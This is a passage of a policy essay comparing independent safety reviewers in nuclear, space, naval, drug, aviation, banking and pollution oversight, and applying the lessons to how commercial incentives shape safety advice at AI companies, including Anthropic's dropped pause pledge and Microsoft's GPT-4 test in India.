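In the same year, scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory asked reactor experts how likely a major release of radioactivity was, so that they could give Congress an estimate. Only a few experts would answer, and Mazuzan reports that their estimates ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year. Even the highest estimate was small, but the scientists warned that none of them had a demonstrable basis in fact. Asking experts for probabilities shows how much they disagree, but the answers are still guesses if the experts lack the relevant knowledge.

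Anderson had also asked whether a separate agency should regulate the industry. Two senior AEC officials, Harold Price and William Mitchell, argued against it because they thought regulators would lose daily contact with the AEC's engineers and laboratories, and that good specialists would not want purely regulatory jobs. David Toll, who studied the question for the Joint Committee, found these arguments more persuasive for a young industry than for one already selling electricity. AI companies could make the same argument today, since most people who understand their newest models are the ones building them.

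Congress split the AEC in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and kept the safeguards committee as its adviser, while a different agency took over research and development. Five years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulator. The regulator no longer had a duty to promote nuclear power, but many of the AEC's regulatory staff had moved to it.

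Meanwhile, the Fermi reactor had gone ahead in small steps. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962) dealt with an application to run it at no more than 1 megawatt of heat, a tiny fraction of its planned power. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of sodium, and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt, and the building contained the radioactivity, as the AEC's staff had expected. But the cause was the kind Brooks had anticipated in 1956, when he warned that untested reactors produce "serious surprises", often from "matters of apparently trivial detail".

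### The safety staff of the space shuttle

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and struck the wing. Shuttle managers decided during the flight that the strike did not threaten the crew. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), safety staff took part in all three main groups that dealt with the problem but were "largely silent".

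Shuttle managers decided how much safety work to buy from NASA's centres, so the safety experts' jobs depended on the programme they were checking. One official at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters. He led a supposedly independent safety review for headquarters before each launch, but he also advised the programme on safety, so he was partly reviewing his own work.

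After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended that NASA set up an independent safety office with direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office at its headquarters but left the field staff, who did most of the safety work, dependent on programme money. An outsider who looked only at headquarters would have missed this dependence. Congress's auditors pointed out the problem in 1990, and a review team did so again in 1999. In 2002 a task force suggested that no shuttle should launch without the agreement of an independent safety body.

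The inquiry also supports part of the case for shared responsibility, because the people most worried about the foam were engineers who worked on the shuttle. A team of them asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, and managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. Others raised concerns in emails that never reached the managers in charge. Better funding for the safety office would have helped only if its staff had taken up the questions these engineers were already asking.

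The engineers' presentation also obscured some of what they knew. Their computer model relied on tests with very small pieces of foam. The last lines of one slide mentioned that they estimated the piece from Columbia's tank to be 640 times larger, but the slide's title suggested that the model erred on the side of caution. A slide could mislead the head of product at an AI company in the same way if it gave the password filter's success rate in large type and mentioned at the bottom that the engineers had tuned the filter on the same attacks used to test it.

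The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would verify that each shuttle was ready to launch, and only it could waive technical requirements, so shuttle managers would need its agreement to fly with a known defect. The board predicted that its recommended changes "will be internally resisted".

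BTW Media reports that NASA created independent engineering capacity and resumed shuttle flights in July 2005, after an outside group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before launch. On the first flight, a large piece of foam broke off another part of the tank, and NASA stopped flights again. Engineers still did not fully understand the hazard, and independent review had not removed it.

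### How the Navy divides authority over submarines

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board cited the US Navy as a model for NASA. The Navy started SUBSAFE, a programme to prevent submarines from flooding, two months after it lost the USS Thresher and 129 men in 1963. A captain could not dive as deep or manoeuvre as freely as usual until independent reviewers had recertified the submarine. The Navy could impose these limits without proving that a particular submarine was dangerous.

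SUBSAFE divides authority among three groups. The programme manager has to deliver the submarine on time and within budget. A group of engineers owns the technical requirements, and a separate organisation checks that everyone has followed them. The manager cannot relax a safety requirement unless both other groups agree, so waivers are rare.

At NASA, the shuttle programme controlled its own waivers. Its list of critical items included 4,222 whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of these had waivers. More than a third of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. Some were unavoidable, because NASA could not redesign or replace the part. But with thousands of waivers on file, a new one would hardly have stood out.

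Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme until 1982, seems at first to have believed the opposite of what SUBSAFE practises. He argued that only an individual can be responsible, and that if nobody can name the person responsible when something goes wrong, nobody ever really was. He worried that if authority was divided, each group could assume that another had dealt with the danger.

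Rickover's organisation, Naval Reactors, designed the Navy's reactors, set the limits within which crews could run them and was responsible for their safety, instead of handing safety to a separate office. Rickover also campaigned for more nuclear ships, so he combined promotion and safety much as the AEC did. Even so, by 2003 the Navy's reactors had run for a combined total of more than 5,500 years without a reactor accident. This record counts against the view that Congress had to split the AEC to make nuclear power safe.

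Part of the explanation is that Naval Reactors did not run the fleet. An admiral with a deadline to get a submarine to sea could not relax the reactor's limits himself. Rickover's engineers shared responsibility for the reactor but not for the operating schedule. Similarly, the engineers who own SUBSAFE's requirements are close to the design but do not manage the budget. Rickover's principle and SUBSAFE are therefore compatible, as long as each requirement has one owner who is not under pressure to deliver.

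Naval Reactors also encouraged its staff to disagree. When nobody offered a minority opinion, managers had to examine the question critically themselves. Contractors sent their recommendations in formal written reports that other experts had reviewed, rather than in slides. Headquarters staff rotated through field jobs, which helped prevent the loss of contact that critics predicted for General Meyer's proposed council of military advisers. The director serves for at least eight years, so he is still there when problems with his early decisions appear.

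These arrangements may not have caused the Navy's success. SUBSAFE had unusual protection from budget cuts, and the Navy could train crews repeatedly on similar ships. The inquiry also chose these programmes for their good records, so it would have left out a badly run programme with the same structure. The Navy never established why the USS Scorpion sank in 1968, but the submarine had not completed its SUBSAFE certification. This suggests that certification helps, though the evidence would be stronger if flooding were known to have caused the loss.

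The inquiry's other example is closer to a purely separate adviser. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation funded by the US government, checks Air Force rockets from the design stage onwards and tells the Air Force in a formal letter whether each is ready for launch. It has its own laboratories and about 2,200 technical staff, so it can test the builders' claims itself, which few of NASA's safety staff could do. Rockets it reviewed failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. Some of that gap may be due to differences in the rockets or what the customers could afford.

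After the Columbia inquiry, members of the House of Representatives asked the director of Naval Reactors, a senior SUBSAFE admiral and an Aerospace Corporation executive what NASA could copy, according to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*.

### A drug safety office that could only advise

Drug regulators get much of their evidence about a medicine after millions of people have started taking it. At the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Office of New Drugs approved medicines for sale and also decided whether to add warnings later or withdraw a medicine from the market. The smaller Office of Drug Safety studied reports of harm and advised the Office of New Drugs, but could not act alone.

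This arrangement came under attack in 2004, when Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Critics told Congress that the FDA had been too slow to act on evidence it had received in 2001. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, then studied how the FDA had handled four other drugs. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2006) concluded that the FDA had no clear and effective process for decisions about drugs already on sale.

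The safety office was in a weaker position than the Office of New Drugs. It had 106 staff to the other office's 715, and had gone through eight directors in ten years. It did not always find out what the Office of New Drugs had done with its recommendations. The Office of New Drugs also organised the meetings where outside experts discussed particular drugs, and sometimes excluded safety staff from them.

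The Office of New Drugs had a reason to resist evidence that it had approved a dangerous medicine, like the people in Lerner and Tetlock's review who had already committed to an opinion. An AI company would have the same problem if only the executives who had approved the coding assistant could withdraw it. But the office also knew the disease and the alternative treatments. Removing a useful drug can harm patients, and a safety office that only counts injuries may miss that harm.

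GAO did not assess the science, so its findings do not show that the safety office was usually right. It also warned that its four cases did not represent all the FDA's decisions. The safety office's managers kept no systematic record of what their staff had recommended or how the Office of New Drugs had responded, so even the FDA could not easily have counted the overrides or compared the advice with what happened to patients.

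Reorganising the offices would not have solved every problem. A more independent safety office would have had the same poor data, because the FDA had no authority to make companies carry out certain studies after approval and its reports of side effects were often incomplete.

The FDA set up a Drug Safety Oversight Board and drafted a policy on major decisions. It also had a process for resolving disputes, but no one had used it, and GAO thought staff might not consider it independent enough. GAO recommended that the FDA track safety issues systematically and clarify the safety office's role in expert meetings. In May 2007, GAO's *Drug Safety* testimony still called for further action. Later that year, Congress gave the FDA power to require studies and new warnings after approval, but did not adopt a proposal by Senators Charles Grassley and Christopher Dodd for a separate drug safety centre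 with its own authority.

### The adviser who did not read the reports

A Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had probably reached a hot pipe shortly after mid-air refuelling. The Ministry of Defence had commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod a few years earlier, and a competent one should have identified this danger.

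Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He described three organisations with apparently distinct roles. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared most of the safety case. A ministry project team was responsible for accepting it. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems presented the work to the ministry as complete without making clear that it had left more than 40% of the hazards open, which meant they needed further work. QinetiQ's representative attended the crucial meeting without having read the reports and asked no searching questions, but QinetiQ later supported the work. The project team accepted the safety case and then mishandled the remaining hazards.

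QinetiQ had neither designed the aircraft nor flown it, so it was independent in the most obvious sense. But its customer was the project team it advised, which wanted to finish. Nobody had made clear what QinetiQ was supposed to check. Many of those involved also assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, which made the safety case seem like paperwork. QinetiQ's involvement may even have made matters worse, because the project team could feel reassured by an independent opinion based on almost no work.

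Haddon-Cave recommended changes that both sides of the dispute could welcome. He wanted a strong, independent regulator, and the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. But he also wanted people who knew the aircraft to write shorter safety cases in-house, replacing the enormous documents that contractors were paid to write and few people would read. As a test drawn from this example, an AI company could ask an independent reviewer to name one claim in the safety case that the reviewer had checked and found wrong or poorly supported.

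### What the banking studies found

Accident inquiries examine one organisation at a time, but the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 let economists compare many banks, because it hit them at about the same time and their risk departments were organised differently. A bank's chief risk officer has much the same role as a separate safety adviser.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of the strength and independence of the risk function at just over 70 of the largest listed American bank holding companies. The index took account of whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, whether the officer was among the bank's five best-paid people, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

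They measured tail risk, the danger of rare but very large losses, by the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks with a higher score before the crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, and better profits and share performance during it. In data from 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year also went with lower tail risk the next.

This does not prove that the risk officers made the banks safer. A cautious chief executive might both promote the risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, in which case the bank would have been safer even if the officer had done nothing. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of permanent differences between banks but not the effect of a new chief executive who changes the bank's lending and its risk department together. On the other hand, a bank that plans to take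 more risk may first strengthen its controls, which would make risk officers look less useful than they are.

The index also combines independence with status. A risk officer among the five best-paid executives will be hard to ignore, but may own a lot of the bank's shares and so lose money when cautious advice reduces profits. The study is therefore better evidence for the value of powerful risk officers than of independent ones.

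Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid came closer to testing separation in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), which compared American banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board with those whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. During the crisis, banks whose officer reported to the board had smaller shareholder losses and a higher return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' capital). More familiar measures of good governance, including board independence, had little relation to performance or were associated with worse performance.

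The result suggests that the risk officer's reporting line matters more than the number of outsiders on the board. But the banks chose their own reporting lines, and those whose risk officers reported directly to the board may already have been more careful or had better directors. The study also covers only one crisis, so a few unusual banks or one type of loan could have affected the result. To rule out these explanations, someone would have to assign reporting lines at random, as economists did with the pay and selection of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

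Neither study measured how accurate the risk officers' advice was. A bank could have done well because its risk officer gave accurate warnings, or because the officer opposed every new kind of loan just before most of them failed. An officer who opposed every new kind of loan would have cost the bank money in a boom. Share prices also reflect little of the harm that a failing bank does to its customers and to taxpayers, and harm to people other than shareholders matters most in a dangerous AI release.

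### What the successful reviewers had in common

Naval Reactors, SUBSAFE and the Aerospace Corporation have the best records among these cases. The table compares them with the reviewers whose advice failed, was not followed or was acted on late.

| Reviewer | Who paid | Source of evidence | Power over the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safeguards committee, 1956 | AEC | Research by the AEC and the applicant | Advised |
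| NASA safety staff, 2003 | Largely the shuttle programme | Mostly the programme's engineers | Advised; headquarters signed the launch certificate |
| FDA Office of Drug Safety, 2006 | FDA | Reports of side effects and its own studies | Advised |
| QinetiQ on the Nimrod | The project team it advised | BAE Systems' reports, largely unread | Endorsed the safety case |
| SUBSAFE reviewers | Navy, with some protection from cuts | Their own checks | Had to agree to any relaxed requirement |
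| Naval Reactors | Navy and Department of Energy | Its own research and testing | Set limits on reactor operation |
| Aerospace Corporation | US government | Its own laboratories and analysis | Certified readiness for launch |

The successful reviewers did not have to meet the project's deadline or budget, but they knew the hardware well enough to challenge the people who built it, and some had designed it. This supports separating safety advisers from schedules and sales, but gives little reason to separate them from engineering.

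They also had their own evidence, or enough staff to test other people's. At NASA, the managers who doubted that the foam was dangerous also controlled whether anyone could photograph the wing. A safety adviser at an AI company will be in a similar position if the product team can refuse her access to the model or the computing power to run a test.

A submarine manager needed the reviewers' agreement to relax a requirement, so he could not go ahead if they said nothing. At NASA, managers took the safety staff's silence to mean there was no problem. Requiring an explicit answer makes it harder for reviewers to avoid a difficult question, although the Nimrod case shows that a careless reviewer may sign without reading the report. Rickover's rule that somebody must be personally responsible helps prevent this, because a named engineer has more to lose than a company does by signing a report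 unread.

The safeguards committee instead gained influence through publication. After 1957 it still had no veto, but the AEC could no longer hide its advice. Publication suits an adviser whose superiors fear public criticism, and it takes few resources. It would work less well for some AI risks, because a detailed report on how to defeat a model's safeguards could help an attacker. A company could still publish the recommendation and the decision while withholding the method.

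All of these safeguards require time and money. The Navy faced no commercial competition, so it could keep a submarine in shallow water for months. It also had detailed, slowly changing requirements for pipes, valves and welds, so everyone could see when a manager was asking for an exception. An AI company that wanted to give a safety adviser sole power to grant waivers would first have to write requirements precise enough to show when a release needed one.

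## How do commercial incentives change the case?

An AI company loses revenue when it holds back a model, and a rival may take its customers. The Navy doesn't face these pressures with its submarines. Even if the company's safety adviser is accurate, well informed and secure in her job, the company may make more money by ignoring her, because most of the harm she warns about would fall on other people.

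### A simple release rule

A company that cares only about money releases a system when

*V* > *p* × *H* × *s*

Here *V* is the value of the release to the company, *p* is the probability of serious harm, *H* is the size of that harm, and *s* is the share of the harm that the company would bear itself through compensation, fines and lost business. The highest *p* the company will accept is therefore *V* / (*H* × *s*).

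Suppose a release is worth $0.5 billion to the company and the same amount to society as a whole, but could cause $100 billion of harm. If the company bears 5% of the harm, a disaster would cost it $5 billion, so it would accept a risk of disaster of up to 10%. Society bears all the harm, so it would accept a risk of only up to 0.5%.

Now the safety adviser correctly reports that the risk is 2%. The expected harm is $2 billion, four times the value of the release. But the company expects to pay only $100 million of that, so it expects to gain $400 million from the release. It would have made the same decision if she had said 1% or 9%, so the accuracy of her estimate doesn't affect the decision.

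The safety reviewer could stop the release if she had a veto and applied society's limit. Otherwise, the law would have to make the company bear more of the harm. At a risk of 2%, the company would hold back only if its share rose above 25%.

The reviewer's estimate matters more when the company has a cheaper option than cancelling the release. Another filter that cut the risk from 2% to 1% would save the company $50 million in expected losses, so the company should be willing to pay up to that much for it. The reviewer of the coding assistant was looking for this kind of fix when she proposed shipping it without browsing. But the same filter is worth $1 billion to society, so if it cost $200 million, the company would refuse it even though its value to society is five times its price.

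A release is rarely worth the same to the company and to society. Users often gain more from a product than they pay for it, which raises the level of risk society should accept. If the release were worth $2 billion to society, society would break even at a 2% risk. But some of the company's revenue may come from customers who would otherwise have bought a similar product from a rival, and the public gains little from those sales. Nobody can estimate *H* or *s* with much confidence, so executives who want to release can choose figures that justify it. Some executives may also hold back for reasons of conscience, which the rule ignores.

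### How money reaches the adviser

An adviser whose income depends on the release has a similar financial interest in it. AI companies publish their safety policies but rarely the pay of the people who apply them, so what follows about these companies is partly inference.

Suppose the adviser owns $1 million of shares in a company worth $100 billion. If the share price fully reflects the release, she gains $5,000 when it goes ahead and loses $50,000 if the disaster happens. She breaks even at a risk of 10%, as the company does. A larger holding would increase both the gain and the loss without changing that figure. Her shares therefore give her the same financial incentives as the company, which leave out the 95% of the harm that falls on others.

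Other arrangements can make her more tolerant of risk than the company is:

| Adviser's pay | Gain from release | Average loss if the disaster happens | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary, no shares | None | None | None |
| $1 million of shares | $5,000 | $50,000 | 10% |
| The same shares, with a half chance of selling before the disaster | $5,000 | $25,000 | 20% |
| The same shares, kept, plus a $20,000 bonus for an on-time launch | $25,000 | $50,000 | 50% |

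These figures leave out the damage a disaster could do to her career, and that risk would make her more careful. And $5,000 may not matter to a well-paid engineer. But an early employee with $50 million of shares would gain $250,000 from the same release. Anthropic's trustees own no shares, while Jared Kaplan, appointed Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, presumably has a large stake as a co-founder.

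A planned stock listing gives staff a date after which they may be able to sell their shares, and it gives executives a reason to avoid bad news before then. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) raises a concern about private fundraising, noting that OpenAI was seeking $6.5 billion at a valuation of $150 billion while planning to abandon the structure that had let its board remove the chief executive. In a 2026 blog post, Goryachev blames the reported end of OpenAI's Preparedness team on the company's push for a listing. In both cases the timing fits a commercial motive but doesn't prove one. A listing could also encourage caution, since investors may sue a company that hid a serious danger from them. However, executives who fear lawsuits may prefer not to receive frank advice in writing.

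Managers can use budgets and promotions to influence even an adviser who owns no part of the company. Caputo pointed out that OpenAI's board got its information from safety groups that the chief executive controlled. He proposed that the board confirm the groups' members, and that the company protect them from dismissal and fund their work with money set aside regardless of its growth. He accepted that this would slow decisions and divert resources from useful products. Testing also needs computing power that the company could use to train models or serve customers, so a safety team probably finds it hardest to get when business is strongest.

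Delaying a release becomes harder once a company announces a launch date. Before the announcement, a two-week delay may matter little, but afterwards the company has to disappoint customers and explain the delay to investors. An adviser who raises a problem early is therefore asking for less than one who raises it in launch week. This too is an inference about AI companies, but it is a practical reason to involve the adviser before the announcement. The pressure from rivals' releases is better documented, because Anthropic has cited competition as a reason for changing its safety policy.

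### Auditors paid by the polluters

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether changing who pays a reviewer changes the review. Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions in three seasons and reported to the state regulator. In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

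The researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random, so a plant could not choose a lenient one. A central fund paid each auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900. Independent engineers repeated 20% of the measurements without warning. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000. The other plants kept choosing their own auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than a proper audit usually cost.

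Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of the plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke. When the engineers repeated the measurements, 59% of their readings were over the limit. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of the permitted level. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

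The reform cut these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly where the central fund paid them, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Gujarat already had safeguards that seemed strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could audit no more than 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. An AI company that rotated its safety advisers but let product managers control their pay might get similarly disappointing results.

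The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how much readings vary), mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, and in the year before the trial it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. The release rule predicts this pattern, since honest reports changed behaviour most where a bad report could lead to a severe penalty. The proportion of readings within the limits hardly rose. Honest advice about an AI model may likewise change little if a company can ignore it without consequences.

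Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each part. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but the researchers had not randomised that change separately. An AI company could copy the surprise checks by having someone else repeat a sample of its safety tests. Rewarding accuracy about catastrophic risk would be harder, because nobody can measure that risk as directly as pollution. The auditors were outside contractors, so the trial bears more directly on who should pay embedded evaluators than on how to pay employees.

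Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, provide closer evidence about employees. Griffin and Tang, whose work Duflo and colleagues cite, compared two teams inside one agency that assessed the same kind of complex debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. This supports separating advisers from sales, although the monitoring team may also have had more recent information.

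### Financial ties and votes on drugs

Financial ties can affect expert judgement even when nobody falsifies a measurement. The FDA asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs, and some members have financial ties to the drug's maker or to a competitor. Pham-Kanter (2014) examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 members on 1,168 questions between 1997 and 2011, and compared members with and without such ties.

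Compared with members without ties, members with ties only to the drug's maker had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, and members who served on an advisory board for that company alone had 4.97 times the odds. If members without ties voted for the company 60% of the time, a figure invented for illustration, members with ties only to the maker would do so about 69% of the time, and those on its advisory board about 88%.

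Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors did not differ measurably from those with no ties. Their competing interests may have cancelled out, or companies may compete to hire the best experts, who may be harder to sway. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016), a conference paper, tries to separate skill from bias because people with industry ties may also have more expertise.

It is also uncertain which way the influence runs, because a company may invite experts who already like its drugs onto its advisory board. Conflicts of interest had little practical effect on the results of votes, according to research reported in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015). Both findings could be right, since a few biased votes need not change the majority. But employees of an AI company who own shares all own them in the same company,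 so their biases would not cancel out or disappear in a larger group.

Rules about share ownership can also miss less obvious financial ties. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, note that the FDA has acted on conflicts of interest among the scientists on its committees but has paid less attention to members from advocacy groups that drug companies fund. An AI company would make the same mistake if it barred an outside reviewer from owning its shares but funded the nonprofit that employed him.

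### Boeing's employees who work for the regulator

More than 1,000 Boeing employees approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. When they do this work, they are legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it, but Boeing still employs them.

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Congressional investigators blamed production pressure and conflicts of interest among Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA, along with other failings, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Boeing had been trying to keep up with a new Airbus model. AirInsight quotes the investigators' finding that some of these employees did not give the FAA important information about the aircraft, even though they had sometimes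 raised concerns inside Boeing. Claims Journal (2020) reported that the FAA also wrote to Boeing in 2019 and 2020 about possible undue pressure on these employees.

In 2021 Boeing moved the management of the delegated employees away from its design engineers and business units. An expert panel required by Congress then interviewed more than 250 people and published its findings in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. The panel concluded that the move had reduced opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, because managers could still affect salaries and the order of furloughs. Some employees who had raised concerns said their assignments had been changed without their asking. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones.

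Boeing's annual check on the delegated engineers had a similar weakness. The company supervisors who helped assess how well the engineers did the regulator's work also had authority over their pay and careers. Higher in the company, product safety accounted for only about 4% of the annual incentive award for 2022, so an executive who ignored safety could have lost little of that award, at least until something went wrong.

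The panel also found that separation caused problems. Some employees hesitated to talk to the delegated engineers about compliance, because an argument might look like interference. Engineers at distant sites felt isolated. Staff doubted that the company's anonymous reporting system was really anonymous, and preferred to tell their own managers about safety problems. So an AI company that takes control of its advisers' pay away from product managers would still need to make it easy for advisers and engineers to argue about a test.

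This evidence comes mostly from interviews, and Boeing's lawyers had briefed some of the people involved. The panel did not investigate the crashes or measure how often pressure changed a decision. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations in September 2024, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). FAA staff also told the panel that their own managers had sometimes made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and the delegated employees, without consulting either.

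### Anthropic's dropped pause pledge

Competition can also change the rules that an adviser applies. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pause pledge it had made in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had pledged to pause both development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

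Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory study was also inconclusive, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the end. Governments had been slow to act. One company might also be unable to provide some of the strongest protections, such as security against the most capable state hackers.

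Anthropic was more direct about its rivals elsewhere. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

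A rival's release reduces the harm that a pause would prevent, but it also provides much of the benefit that the public would otherwise miss. In the invented release with a 2% risk, if a rival would bring about 80% of both the benefit and the harm anyway, going ahead would add $0.1 billion of value for society and $0.4 billion of expected harm. The expected harm would still exceed the benefit, so Anthropic's argument depends on its presence making other developers or the law safer.

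There is some evidence that one company's safety policy can influence its rivals. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one, and that the ideas behind these policies informed later laws. But if rivals copied Anthropic's promises, they may also follow it in retreating from them.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* sums up one criticism in its title. The more serious objection is that a pledge to pause matters most when competitors are not pausing, so dropping it because they continue removes it when it would have had an effect. Semafor quotes a board member who favoured a flexible response over "tying [ourselves] to the mast", but Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected to change his mind, which is also a reason to make a binding pledge.

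In Anthropic's defence, it could have kept the pledge and quietly defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet. It says it rejected this option because that would have undermined the policy's purpose. The goals in its new roadmaps are not binding, although it grades its own progress in public. The new policy requires outside review of Anthropic's risk reports only in certain circumstances, which did not yet apply to its models in February 2026. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

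The old pledge gave a safety adviser something like a veto. If she established that a model had crossed a threshold and the protections were not ready, the policy called for a pause. Under the new policy, executives can weigh the same finding against a competitor's progress. But the change may make it easier to be candid, because colleagues have less reason to fight over the wording of a report that no longer triggers a pause.

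### Do markets reward caution?

Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful. A dangerous product can drive away customers, damage a company's reputation and lead to lawsuits, so the company bears more of the harm. If the company in the invented example expected to lose $100 billion, the amount Google's parent company lost over Bard's mistakes, it would accept a risk of only 0.5%, the same risk that society would accept. But Google's investors may have been worried that it was falling behind in AI, which would encourage a company to hurry.

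Customers mainly reward protection against harm to themselves. A business that buys the coding assistant will care a great deal about stolen passwords, so the developer has a good commercial reason to listen to an adviser who warns about them. The business has much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a biological weapon. The kind of reputation that wins business also depends on what the customer wants. In Gujarat, an auditor could attract clients by being known for leniency.

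Liability has a limit, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at its restructuring in October 2025, going by the value of the Foundation's stake. It could have paid for at most 5% of a $10 trillion catastrophe, whatever a court ordered. For risks on that scale, penalties for poor precautions would have to come before the disaster, as they did in Gujarat for factories that exceeded pollution limits.

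Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation. That would mean customers and investors don't reward caution enough for a company to profit from pausing alone. The executives have an interest in saying this, since it excuses them from trying, and OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that a company will sometimes give up a launch.

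Boeing had strong commercial reasons to avoid a crash. The 737 MAX was still grounded in July 2020, sixteen months after its second crash. But the prospect of such losses could not make managers act on dangers that they did not recognise or that their staff were afraid to report. Greater liability therefore makes accurate advice more valuable. If the company in the invented example bore 30% of the harm, it would cancel the release if its adviser put the risk at 2%, but go ahead if she put it at 1%. Everyone who wanted the launch would then have a reason to press her for the lower figure.

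## What happened when safety advice met AI release decisions?

Outsiders know how companies handled safety advice in only a handful of AI release decisions, most of them OpenAI's. Much of the evidence comes from parties with a stake in the story, including OpenAI, its former employees and lawyers suing it. A few facts are firmer because a company has admitted them.

### GPT-4 in India

OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review AI systems before release. Before GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Microsoft tested it on users of its Bing search engine in India. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet summarising a New Yorker investigation, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance.

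Microsoft has confirmed that it used GPT-4 in tests in India, after its spokesperson, Frank Shaw, first told the New York Times that it had not. The denial may have been a mix-up, because Microsoft had told Semafor in 2023 that it began testing a chat feature based on earlier models in India in late 2020. The claim that Microsoft bypassed the board comes from insiders.

If a release needed the joint board's approval, the board formally shared authority over the release. But Microsoft could evidently give Bing's users access to the model without that approval, so in practice Microsoft decided, and the board's veto gave it little control.

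Tasha McCauley, a director of OpenAI's nonprofit, also heard about the test informally, after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. Madhyamam adds that OpenAI's leaders did not know about the test at the time. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against it, unless the advice came from someone more junior.

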